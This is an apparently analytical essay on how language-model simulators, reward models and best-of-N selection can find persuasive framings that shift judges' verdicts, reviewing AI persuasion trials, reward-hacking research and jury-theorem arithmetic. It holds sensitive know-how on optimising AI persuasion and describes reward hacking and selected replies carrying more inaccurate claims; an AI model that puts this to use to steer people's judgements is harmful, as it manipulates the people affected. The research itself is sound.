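In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how samples of Americans would respond to the materials of 70 survey experiments. In their working paper, the predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones across 476 effects, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. *Nature* published the final version in July 2026. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the newspaper taz, the model usually got the direction right but overestimated the size of effects about twofold, as did human forecasters. It was much less accurate on 15 large studies.

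The overestimate does not matter for choosing, since doubling every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged. But 0.85 cannot be used as ρ, because that correlation covers experiments on many topics, with treatments of varying strength, while a presenter has to distinguish between versions of one question. Suppose average effects differ between experiments with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the effects of messages within an experiment differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A model that predicts each experiment's average perfectly but cannot rank the messages within it has an overall correlation of 0.96, even though its ρ for the presenter's purpose is zero.

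Studies that compare many treatments for one outcome come closer to the presenter's problem. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used one that tested 11 climate messages and other interventions on 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models predicted each participant's answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions.

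A model that predicts 9 points too high for every message still ranks them perfectly, so an average miss of 9 points need not make a model useless for choosing messages, even when σ is 1.5. When Li and Ji rewrote three interventions to reverse their persuasive force, the predicted effects on attitudes generally moved the right way, but the predicted effects on behaviour moved in no consistent direction. All three models were small (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and well behind the best of 2026, so a presenter with a stronger model might do better.

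Li and Ji's more durable finding is that choosing a prompt that made simulated answers resemble those of real people who had received no treatment worsened the estimates of the effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. So a presenter cannot judge its simulator by how realistic the answers look. It needs to check the simulator against real experiments with known effects, preferably on messages similar to the ones it wants to rank.

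Nor can it remove the errors by simulating more people. A simulator's prediction for message i is the true effect plus a bias B(i) plus random noise. Averaging over a million simulated respondents removes the noise and leaves the bias, because every simulated respondent comes from the same model and misreads the message in the same way. If the biases have standard deviation b and are unrelated to the true effects, then however many people the presenter simulates, ρ cannot exceed

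σ/√(σ² + b²).

With σ = 1.5 and b = 3, ρ is 0.45. Using several models helps only to the extent that their biases differ. If the biases of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of models raises ρ only to 0.58. Li and Ji found that the errors of their three models had a broadly similar structure, which suggests that the models share part of their bias.

A ρ of 0.45 is still useful when candidates take almost no effort to produce. By choosing the top-ranked of a million presentations, the presenter would gain 3.3 points, compared with the 2.7 it could gain by testing presentations on 100,000 people without a simulator. Combining the two methods would gain more. Testing the fifty highest-ranked of the million on 2,000 people each would gain about 5.1 points, and spreading only 10,000 people over the top twelve would gain 4.3. These figures depend on the normal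 curve holding far out in the tail. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between human data and model predictions, and a presenter could use the same methods.

Simulators may be weakest on interactions. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The simulation reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A presenter that used a simulator's predictions to combine frames might choose each feature well but miss that two of them clash.

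### Automated search for the best frame

Dütting and colleagues model this kind of search formally. In their model, a frame changes what the judge believes before seeing any evidence. The presenter may also have a *signalling scheme*, a rule that fixes what it will reveal in each possible state of the world. The judge updates on what the presenter reveals and takes the action that looks best.

A well-known example, adapted in the paper, shows how much a small change of belief can matter. A prosecutor always recommends conviction when the defendant is guilty and does so half the time when the defendant is innocent. (The paper's text swaps the two cases, but its numbers fit only this version.) A judge who starts out 33% sure of guilt acquits everyone, because a recommendation to convict still leaves innocence slightly more likely. A frame that raises the starting belief to one third makes guilt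 and innocence equally likely after such a recommendation. The model assumes the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, so the judge now follows the recommendation and the conviction rate rises from zero to about 66%.

Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are typical when the signalling scheme is fixed. A tiny error in predicting the judge's belief can then leave the presenter much worse off. They also prove that finding the best belief to induce is NP-hard, so no fast method works in all cases unless many problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are in fact easy. This is true even if frames can induce any belief and the presenter knows which belief each frame induces.

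But the theorem gives judges little protection. The presenter's problem gets harder as the number of possible states and signals grows, because a belief that helps the presenter after one signal may hurt after another. With a finite list of frames, the presenter can try each one, in time proportional to the length of the list. For a single yes/no question with no further signals, the presenter only needs to pick the frame with the highest predicted share of yes answers. If the presenter can also choose what to reveal, the jumps disappear, small prediction errors cause only small losses, and good approximations become easier to compute.

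In their experiment on that combined problem, a language model wrote a slogan and product description for a fictional clothing brand, starting from text that the real brand Patagonia uses. GPT-5.2 estimated what the target customers would believe after reading the text, a language model scored its accuracy, and a solver worked out the best pattern of discounts. The writing model then received the resulting score and an account of how its last change had affected that score, and the cycle repeated. As writers, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 improved on the starting text, but Claude made bolder changes and reached the higher score.

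Dütting and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's estimates of readers' beliefs with the beliefs of 55 people, and the two were very close. But those people read only the starting text. The improved scores are predictions for texts that the search selected because GPT-5.2 predicted they would do well, so the winner's curse applies. The experiment shows that an automated search can raise a predicted effect, but not how much of the increase would occur with human readers.

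### When more search makes the result worse

If prediction errors are normally distributed, they may account for a large share of the winner's apparent lead, but that share stays the same however many candidates there are. The true gain therefore keeps growing with e(N). With such errors, a presenter with a poor predictor wastes much of its effort but is never worse off for searching further.

Other kinds of error can reverse this. The problem is known in AI research from *reward models*, which predict how people would rate a language model's answers. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the gap between predicted and true reward grows in a regular way as optimisation gets stronger. Typically, true quality first improves and then declines, while the predicted score keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the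 *hacking threshold* in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

An inaccurate predictor does not always produce this rise and fall, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes it as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. In the simplest counterexample, given in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the predictor overrates every candidate by the same amount and therefore ranks them perfectly.

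Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what decides the matter. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at rank u in the predictions, where u runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The expected true value of the top-ranked of N candidates is

∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1. With 64 candidates, about half of it lies in the top 1% of predictions. Adding candidates therefore hurts only if Q decreases near u = 1, however good the predictor is elsewhere.

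How the gain changes as the presenter chooses from more presentations depends on whether an extreme prediction is better explained by a high true value or a large error. Gui and colleagues assume that true values have a limit, as framing effects must, and that errors are independent of them. If errors are normal, each extra point of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a very high prediction is strong evidence of a high true value. If the errors have exponential tails, each extra point reduces the probability by the same factor, so all extreme predictions are equally strong evidence and the gain levels off. With still heavier tails, the error needed to produce a very high prediction is about equally likely whatever the true value. The highest predictions are then almost no evidence of the true value, and the gain eventually falls back to zero.

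The errors can also be larger for bad candidates than for good ones. A simulator might be less reliable on bizarre texts, which also work poorly on real people. Its top-ranked texts would then be mostly bizarre ones, and the presenter's choice could shift verdicts less than a random choice would. Gui and colleagues show that this can happen even when the errors are normally distributed.

Even a rare fault in the predictor can cause trouble. Suppose σ is 1.5 and the predictor's ordinary errors also have a standard deviation of 1.5, so that ρ is 0.71. Suppose it also overrates one candidate in a thousand by 20 points, for reasons unrelated to the true effect.

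| Candidates N | Gain without the fault (points) | Gain with the fault (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

With a thousand candidates, there is usually at least one overrated text, and the search picks it. With a million, there are about a thousand overrated texts and the search can choose the best of them, so the gain recovers. A check on a hundred candidates would probably reveal nothing wrong, because it would usually include no faulty prediction. Gui and colleagues make the general point that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking stays almost invisible until the number of candidates, N, is around 1/δ.

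In practice they found such failures to be rare. When learned reward models chose among 32 answers to each of many questions in several subjects, failures occurred only in code generation. This is mildly encouraging for a presenter, but 32 answers is a small search, and the answers were not written to raise the score. A loop like the one in Dütting and colleagues' experiment rewrites its text in response to the predictor, so it may find overrated texts much sooner than random sampling would.

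A trial on people is much less prone to extreme errors than the simulator, because the sampling error of a percentage is close to normal and, with groups of equal size, has nearly the same spread for every candidate near 50%. A presenter can therefore use human respondents to catch the simulator's worst mistakes. In the example with 10,000 candidates, about ten of the fifty highest-ranked texts are there only because of the fault. Testing each of the fifty on 2,000 new people exposes those ten and raises the expected gain from 1.6 points to about 4.7.

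## Experiments that selected the most persuasive of several texts

A presenter that predicts effects with accuracy ρ should gain ρσe(N). Testing this on people requires comparing a group that receives an ordinary text with a group that receives the highest-ranked of N texts from the same source. Few experiments have done this.

The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Across its three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 positions on British political issues, such as that the UK should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted seven turns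 on average. A control group chatted about something non-political, such as cats.

### A reward model that picks each reply

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. At every turn, the persuading model wrote 12 replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest prediction. Other participants, chosen at random, talked to the same models without this selection.

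The table shows how far each model moved opinion relative to the control group, in points.

| Model | Candidates per turn | Without selection | With selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | 0.06 |
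| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 |

Selection added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75) to the effect of the two Llama models, which are open, so anyone can download and retrain them. This average includes versions that the researchers had also trained to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, but imitation alone added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. The frontier models had already been trained extensively by their developers. Selection changed their effect by −0.08 points (−1.05 to 0.88) with 12 candidates and by 0.80 points (0.33 to 1.26) with 20.

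e(N) is 1.63 for 12 independent normal draws and 1.87 for 20. Dividing the gains by these numbers gives a ρσ of about 1.4 points per conversation for the open models and 0.4 for the frontier models with 20 candidates. With a ρσ of 0.4, the expected gain from 12 candidates is 0.7 points. This is well inside the interval around −0.08, so the two frontier results do not contradict each other.

The division cannot separate ρ from σ. The open models' result would be the same if their replies varied by 1.4 points and the reward model ranked them perfectly, or if they varied by 2.8 points and the reward model had an accuracy of 0.5. The trial also does not show how the gain grows with N. Going from 12 candidates to 20 should raise the gain by only 15%, about 0.1 points for the frontier models, which is too little for the trial to have detected.

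### Choosing seven times in one conversation

The formula describes one choice among N texts, but the reward model chose a reply at every turn. If a conversation has seven turns and each reply adds an independent effect to the final opinion, the open models' 2.32 points are seven gains of 0.33 points each. For a single turn, ρσ is then 0.33/1.63, or 0.20.

These turns are analogous to the dimensions of a text. The spread across whole conversations is √7 times the spread for one turn, so ρσ for a whole conversation is about 0.54. A presenter that wrote 12 complete conversations and used the one with the highest predicted effect would gain only 0.9 points. The trial's gain is larger because the system could choose the best of 12 replies at each of seven turns, which gave it 12^7 (about 36 million) possible sequences.

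At the other extreme, one reply might produce the whole effect, in which case the figure of 1.4 is correct. The truth is probably in between, since a participant already convinced by the second reply has little further to move. A presenter that submits one fixed text chooses only once, so it would probably gain less than 2.32 points from 12 candidates of similar variety.

Repeated choice also changes what σ measures. The reward model's input included everything the participant had written so far, so it could select one reply for someone worried about heating bills and another for someone worried about the climate. σ therefore includes differences in what works on a particular person at a particular moment. If two replies were equally persuasive on average, a presenter who had to send the same text to many judges would gain nothing by choosing between them, but selection with the reward model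 could still increase persuasion by matching each reply to the right person.

These complications do not affect predictions about a larger search of the same kind. Whether one turn matters or all seven do, going from 12 candidates per turn to a thousand multiplies the predicted gain by 3.24/1.63, or about two. The open models would gain 4.6 points and the frontier models about 1.4. Both figures assume that the reward model ranks the top few of a thousand replies as reliably as it ranks 12, which nobody has checked.

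### Less variety in the frontier models' replies

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection helped the frontier models less because their replies were more consistent, so the reward model had less variation to select from. This fits the formula if the reward model was equally accurate for both groups and the frontier models' replies varied about a third as much as the open models' replies.

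Their evidence is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for each model's candidates. If the scores are calibrated, so that a reply scored one point higher does one point better on average, this standard deviation equals ρσ. A low value could therefore mean that the replies are equally persuasive or that they differ in ways the reward model cannot detect.

Other results favour their explanation over two alternatives. Over 26,000 of the conversations in the first experiment were with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the reward model was trained on far more of its writing than of any other model's. Selection still barely helped that version, so the reward model's unfamiliarity with frontier models' writing is unlikely to explain their small gains. It is also unlikely that frontier models were already too persuasive to improve. The larger Llama started only a point below the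 August 2024 GPT-4o and gained about 2 points. In the experiment with 20 candidates, the most persuasive frontier models gained more than the less persuasive ones, although that difference could be noise.

The frontier models' replies varied a great deal when their instructions varied. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation to one of eight prompts for strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence. In the experiment with 20 candidates, the best prompt, facts and evidence, did 3.0 points better than the average of the eight. The worst was "deep canvassing", which starts by drawing out the person's own views, and it did 3.3 points worse than average. After subtracting sampling error, the spread across prompts was about 2.0 points.

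The theory predicts a gain of 2.9 points, because the best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The actual gain was 3.0 points, although with only eight prompts it could easily have been a point higher or lower.

A presenter would have had to choose its prompt from earlier data. The first experiment tested all eight prompts in two rounds of conversations, and the effects in each round correlated at nearly 0.9 with those in the later experiment. Choosing with that accuracy has an expected gain of about 2.6 points. The facts prompt did best in one round and later gained the full 3.0 points, while a prompt to argue like a professional debater did best in the other and later gained only 1.3.

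At each turn, the reward model chose among candidates generated from a single prompt. The researchers therefore describe their result as a likely lower bound on what selection can do. Selection may do much more than this with frontier models, since most of the variety the researchers measured was between prompts.

### The best combination of conditions

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of choosing the best combination of model, prompt, training method and use of personal data. They fitted a statistical model to part of the data, used it to predict which conditions would be most persuasive in the rest, and took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the effect was about 26 points.

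The winner's curse does not inflate the 15.9-point figure, because the predictions came from other participants' data. But the figure is an average over only 500 conversations, so sampling error could make it about 1.4 points too high or too low.

The separate results almost add up to this figure. With selected replies, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by an average of 12.7 points across the eight prompts. The facts prompt did about 3.1 points better than the average prompt for that model. Together these make 15.8 points, and personal data adds perhaps another 0.2. This is some evidence that a presenter can combine separate advantages, though it covers only a few of them and both calculations use many of the same conversations.

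Personalisation added an average of only 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5. The researchers tried giving the persuading model a person's initial opinion and reasons, training models on conversations that included personal details, and giving those details to the reward model. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

They take this as evidence that the same messages work on most people. If so, a presenter that must show all its judges the same text loses little by not tailoring it to each one. However, models without the personal details could still learn about a person during the chat and adapt to what she said. The 0.43 points are therefore the gain from adding personal data to a live conversation, and tailoring a fixed text might produce a larger gain.

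Models have also changed since those experiments, which ended in May 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders on ten British policy issues. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinion by 8.3 points. The AI moved it 4.6 points more, about 13 in total. It also beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2.

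The AI's lead over debaters disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. Its usual replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. The total effect of 13 points is therefore a poor estimate of how much a presenter could gain by rephrasing a short question.

### More claims and less accurate ones

The persuasion experiments allowed a lot of added information, so they did not test framing alone. In the experiment with 20 candidates, frontier models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation under the facts prompt and about two under the deep canvassing prompt. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The 2.0-point spread between prompts is therefore weak evidence of how far a presenter could move a verdict if the facts had to stay the same.

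Selection by the reward model had a smaller effect on the number of claims, adding 1.15 per conversation for the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, this explains about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The other 2 points are not necessarily due to wording, because the reward model could have preferred a reply with one striking fact to a reply with one dull fact, even though both contain the same number of claims.

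Selecting replies also reduced the share of claims rated accurate by 2.2 percentage points for the open models, although nobody had trained the reward model to prefer falsehoods. Under the most persuasive combination of conditions, conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, in the average conversation.

False claims were probably a by-product of making many claims, rather than the source of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence wherever that would help, its claims became less accurate, but it persuaded people no better than it did with the ordinary facts prompt. (The estimate was 0.7 points lower, within sampling error.)

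A presenter that may vary only wording, order and emphasis cannot use the most effective method in these experiments, which was to supply more facts. It could still choose which of the permitted facts to put first and which to mention in passing, and the reward model's gain may have come partly from such choices. The trial never held the facts constant, so we cannot tell how much.

### Text messages and headlines

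The content varies much less in trials of short messages. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) sent 47,306 American patients either one of 19 sets of text messages or no message before a doctor's appointment. The messages raised flu vaccination by 2.1 percentage points on average. The most successful set, which said that a flu shot was reserved for the patient, raised it by 4.6 points.

The winner therefore led the average message by 2.5 points, but much of that lead could be luck. With about 2,400 patients per group, the standard error of each vaccination rate is about 1 point, so the best of 19 identical messages would appear to lead by 1.9 points by chance. The shrinkage formula reduces the actual lead to about 1.1 points.

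Milkman and colleagues' later trial of 22 messages supports the lower figure, since its best message beat the average by about 1 point. The trial included nearly 690,000 pharmacy customers, or about 30,000 per message, so the standard error was only about 0.3 points. The best message again suggested that a shot had been set aside, this time by saying it was "waiting for you". Neither experts nor members of the public predicted that it would win, so a presenter relying on their judgement would probably have missed it.

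Both trials measured whether people got vaccinated, which takes far more effort than answering a question, so the spread among judges could be larger.

News websites have run many more searches, each small. Upworthy, an American site known for its headlines, tested several combinations of headline and image for each article on random visitors, then used the combination that drew the most clicks. J. Nathan Matias and colleagues (2021) published an archive of 32,487 of these tests. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) used the archive to show that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by about 2.3% in relative terms.

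That change is tiny in absolute terms, because only one or two visitors in a hundred clicked at all. The archive is good evidence that an organisation can routinely run thousands of searches for better wordings, but it provides only weak evidence about verdicts, because readers may click on a headline because they doubt it and each test compared only a few versions.

### Learned adversaries and selected debaters

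Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan (2020) searched far more possibilities, but in a simple game rather than a text. Participants chose between two options a hundred times, and some choices earned a reward. An AI adversary decided when each option would give a reward, to make people choose one of them more often. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so neither was better overall and only the timing could differ.

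The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate how people make such choices. They then trained the adversary against this network, which allowed far more training than would have been possible with people. When they tested the adversary on real participants, the participants chose its target about 70% of the time.

A shift of 20 points from timing alone is much larger than most framing effects. The adversary had about 10^46 ways to place the rewards and could respond to each choice as the participant made it. But participants did not see equal evidence about the two options. The adversary tended to assign rewards to the option it was steering people away from when they were unlikely to choose it, so they did not see those rewards. A presenter that must show every judge the same facts cannot hide evidence in this way.

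Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein later held a competition to design reward schedules for a similar task. A schedule based on a quantitative model of human choice biased people more than schedules based on psychological intuition did. This supports the idea that a good simulator helps a presenter search for persuasive presentations, but the evidence again comes only from a repetitive game with small rewards.

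In debate experiments published in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a language model debate a question about a story that the judge could not read. The models they used are now several generations old. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write several arguments and used the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the debaters' win rates, which shows that best-of-N selection can work on arguments about a fixed text. The debaters could still choose which passages to quote, so much of the variation between arguments was in emphasis.

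Human judges chose the right answer in 88% of the debates, compared with 60% without help. In tests with AI judges, accuracy improved as the debaters became more persuasive, because selection helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. How much one side gains therefore depends on what the other side does. A presenter with no opponent keeps its whole gain, whether it is right or wrong, and a win rate against an equally selective opponent cannot be converted into a σ for an unopposed presenter.

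### Larger searches with the facts held fixed

No published experiment appears to have selected the best of thousands of presentations of one question, all containing the same facts, and measured its effect on new human judges. In the experiments with texts, people saw the best of at most a few dozen candidates at a time. The formula predicts that going from 20 candidates to a million multiplies the gain by 2.6, but no experiment has tested this on people. The experiments also used different materials and measured different outcomes, so comparing them cannot show how the gain grows with the number of candidates.

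The missing experiment would not be especially large. A researcher could fix a list of facts, have a language model write a thousand texts that each state all of them, and randomly assign people to read the highest-ranked of either 12 texts or the full thousand. If ρσ were 1.4, the value the simple division gives for the open models, the second group's verdict should be about 2.3 points more favourable. About 2,000 participants would be enough to detect this with measurements as precise as those of Hackenburg and colleagues. But ρσ could easily be as low as 0.4 when the facts are fixed, in which case the predicted difference would be 0.7 points and the experiment would need about 20,000 people.

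## From percentage points to decided verdicts

If effects in percentage points always added up, choosing the better version of each of fifty 3-point frames would raise a verdict from 50% to 125%. Each of the fifty measurements could be correct, but a frame that shifts a verdict by 3 points near 50% can't shift it as much near 100%.

The textbook chapter *Binary Outcomes* shows the same problem in data on 753 married American women. A straight-line model estimates that each child under six lowers a woman's chance of having a paid job by about 30 percentage points. The model predicts a chance of −48% for a 35-year-old with four young children if neither she nor her husband went to college and she is average in other respects. The chapter attributes this impossible number to the mistaken assumption that a fourth child changes the probability as much as the first.

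### Leanings and a cut-off

Suppose every judge has a leaning towards yes or no, on a scale without end points, and says yes when her leaning is above zero. A favourable presentation raises every leaning by the same amount, x, so it changes the answers only of judges whose leaning was between −x and 0. When only 10% of judges say yes, most are far below zero, so the same x changes fewer answers than when about half say yes and many are close to zero.

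If the leanings follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal curve, the share who say yes is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(m + x))),

where m is the average leaning before the shift. Solving for m + x gives

ln(p/(1−p)) = m + x.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a yes. If frames each raise the leanings by a fixed amount, their effects therefore add up in log-odds, and the share of yeses never passes 100%, however many frames there are.

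The two versions of the 3-point frame get 51.5% and 48.5%. Their log-odds are 0.06 and −0.06, so the gap is 0.12. The same log-odds gap equals only 1.1 percentage points if the average verdict is 10%, and about 0.1 points if it is 1%.

Some researchers dislike explaining answers by an unobservable leaning. *Binary Outcomes* points out that they can assume the S-shaped curve directly and get the same formula.

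### Twenty frames and fifty

Using the better version of each of twenty 3-point frames raises the log-odds by 20 × 0.06, or 1.2. That moves a verdict from 50% to about 77%, slightly less than the 80% that adding percentage points would give. It moves a verdict from 10% to about 27%, whereas adding percentage points would give 40%. Fifty frames raise the log-odds by 3, which moves a verdict from 50% to about 95%, or from 10% to about 69%.

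A presenter who wants a no can use the other version of each frame. The table gives both ends of the reachable range, with its width in brackets. The starting verdict is for a text with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable versions. The rows for an imperfect search assume that the presenter finds two-thirds of the possible gain, as it does with twenty frames and a trial of 1,000 people.

| Frames and search | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
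|---|---|---|
| 20, perfect | 23.1 to 76.9 (53.7) | 3.2 to 27.0 (23.7) |
| 20, imperfect | 31.0 to 69.0 (38.0) | 4.8 to 19.8 (15.1) |
| 50, perfect | 4.7 to 95.3 (90.5) | 0.5 to 69.1 (68.5) |
| 50, imperfect | 11.9 to 88.1 (76.2) | 1.5 to 45.1 (43.6) |

At 10%, most of the range lies above the starting point, because there is little room below it.

The imperfect rows overstate the presenter's gain for a proposal that starts at 10% support. Each frame's gap shrinks from 3 points at 50% support to 1.1 at 10%, while the sampling error shrinks only from 3.2 points to 1.9. With a trial of 1,000 people, the presenter would therefore get about 43% of the gain instead of two-thirds, and twenty frames would bring the verdict to 16%, not 20%. The presenter would need a trial of about 2,800 people to do as well as it does with 1,000 at 50%.

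These results depend only slightly on the choice of a logistic curve. With normally distributed leanings, twenty frames would move 50% to 77% and 10% to 30%, and fifty frames would move 50% to 97% and 10% to 73%.

### Whether the log-odds really add

The choice of scale matters more when someone asks whether two frames interfere. Suppose 10% say yes to a plain text and 20% say yes when either of two frames is added alone. With both frames, adding the effects in percentage points predicts 30%, adding them in log-odds predicts 36%, and adding them in a model with normally distributed leanings predicts 34%. If an experiment finds 34%, a researcher using percentage points will report that the frames reinforce each other, one using log-odds will report that they interfere, and one using the normal model will report that they do neither.

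The teaching page *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes* gives a real example using the rates at which police search the vehicles of drivers they stop. The search rate for Black men, 15.6%, was higher than any of the models predicted from race and sex separately. If it had been close to 12.2%, the models would have disagreed in this way.

Political scientists who expect effects to shrink near 0 and 100% often fit a log-odds model without an interaction term, a practice that Rainey (2015) criticises in *Compression and Conditional Effects*. The shape of the model's curve produces an interaction in percentage points whether or not the data contain one. Rainey's simulations show that adding the missing term removes most of this bias. Additive log-odds are therefore a hypothesis for a presenter to check on texts that combine several frames. In the tick-box experiment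 by Johnson and colleagues, the effects added almost exactly in percentage points but not in log-odds.

### Small, middle and large assumptions

A σ of 6.7 points, which the twenty frames require, is too high for most political questions. To see what more typical values imply, take K equally strong frames with two versions each and write the presenter's shift as

shift in log-odds = 0.04 × σ × √K × h × ρ.

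Near 50%, one percentage point equals 0.04 in log-odds. The best combination lies σ√K above average if the frames' effects add, as they do in the derivation for K dimensions. The factor h is the share of that gain left after the frames overlap. It was 0.4 in the example where weak interference cut the gain from 30 points to 12. Multiplying by the prediction accuracy ρ is a good approximation for frames with two versions. In the trial of twenty frames on 1,000 people, ρ is 0.69 and the presenter finds 66% of the gain.

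| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread σ (points) | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Number of frames K | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Share left after overlap, h | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Prediction accuracy ρ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Shift in log-odds | 0.004 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Range from 50% | 49.9 to 50.1 | 46.3 to 53.7 | 7.3 to 92.7 |
| Range from 10% | 9.96 to 10.04 | 8.7 to 11.4 | 0.9 to 58.6 |

The values of σ come from the three kinds of question for which there is evidence: settled political choices, policies on which many people have loosely held views, and unfamiliar choices. The other values are guesses about what is plausible.

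The large column is close to the case of fifty 3-point frames, which have a σ of 10.6. In the middle column, each of the twenty frames has a gap of 0.9 points, so the presenter gains 3.7 points. The presenter would gain 3.9 points by searching a thousand unrelated presentations with the same σ and ρ, so the middle result does not depend much on the assumption that texts divide into frames.

To compare the assumptions, change one at a time and leave the others at their middle values. The verdict starts at 50%.

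| Assumption changed | Verdict at its small value | Verdict at its large value |
|---|---|---|
| Spread σ | 50.8% | 67.9% |
| Number of frames K | 51.9% | 55.9% |
| Overlap h | 52.1% | 55.3% |
| Prediction accuracy ρ | 51.9% | 55.6% |

When we don't know what kind of question the judges face, the spread, σ, matters most. Its plausible values differ by a factor of 25, while each of the other three assumptions changes the shift by a factor of about 3. Most of the variation in σ comes from differences between kinds of question, so once we know the kind, all four assumptions matter about equally. For policies on which people have loose views, for example, σ is between 1 and 4 points, and the verdict would be between 51.9% and 57.5%.

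The number of frames has a modest effect here because σ stays fixed, so more frames means weaker ones.

### Majorities

Suppose each judge says yes with the same probability, independently of the others, and a simple majority decides. The table shows the chance of a yes before and after two shifts.

| Judges | From 48.5% to 51.5% | From 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% to 51.5% | 45% to 55% |
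| 11 | 46% to 54% | 37% to 63% |
| 101 | 38% to 62% | 16% to 84% |
| 1,001 | 17% to 83% | under 0.1% to over 99.9% |
| 10,001 | 0.1% to 99.9% | near 0% to near 100% |

If ten thousand judges are evenly divided on a question, a single frame that shifts verdicts by 3 percentage points decides the result. Hewitt and colleagues similarly argue that choosing an above-average advertisement over a below-average one could easily decide a close election. In their simulations, a campaign with a $5 million budget gains about 15,000 votes by testing its advertisements. If three million people vote, that is half a percentage point, which matters only when the race is very close.

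The mathematics is Condorcet's jury theorem, which people normally cite in favour of large groups. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, if each member is independently right with a probability p above one half, the share of correct votes approaches p as the group grows, so a correct majority becomes almost certain. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* describes curves that start at a p of 50.5% and run to groups of 9,999. At that p and group size, the majority would be right 84% of the time. The theorem also applies to any other bias, so if the presentation gives each judge a 50.5% chance of saying yes, the majority of a group of 9,999 will say yes 84% of the time, whether or not yes is correct.

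With a very large panel, a presenter can decide any question whose verdict it can move past 50%. A shift of 1.2 in log-odds is enough to get a yes whenever the neutral verdict is above 23%, and a no whenever it is below 77%. The presenter can therefore choose either answer when the neutral verdict is between 23% and 77%, which is the same range it can reach from 50%. With the middle assumptions, it can do this only between 46.3% and 53.7%.

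### What larger panels average out

Larger panels reduce the random error that comes from which judges happen to serve and what mood they are in. They don't reduce an error that every judge shares. If the presentation comes at random from a pool with spread σ, and n judges all see it, the variance of the share who say yes is about

σ² + 2,500/n.

Only the second term falls as n grows. Suppose the average verdict is 45% and σ is 5 points. The chance of a yes majority is 24% with 101 judges and 17% with 1,001. Adding more judges never brings it below 16%, because one presentation in six is more than 5 points above average. The two terms are equal when n is 100, so adding judges beyond that soon stops helping. With a σ of 1.5 points, they are equal at about 1,100 judges.

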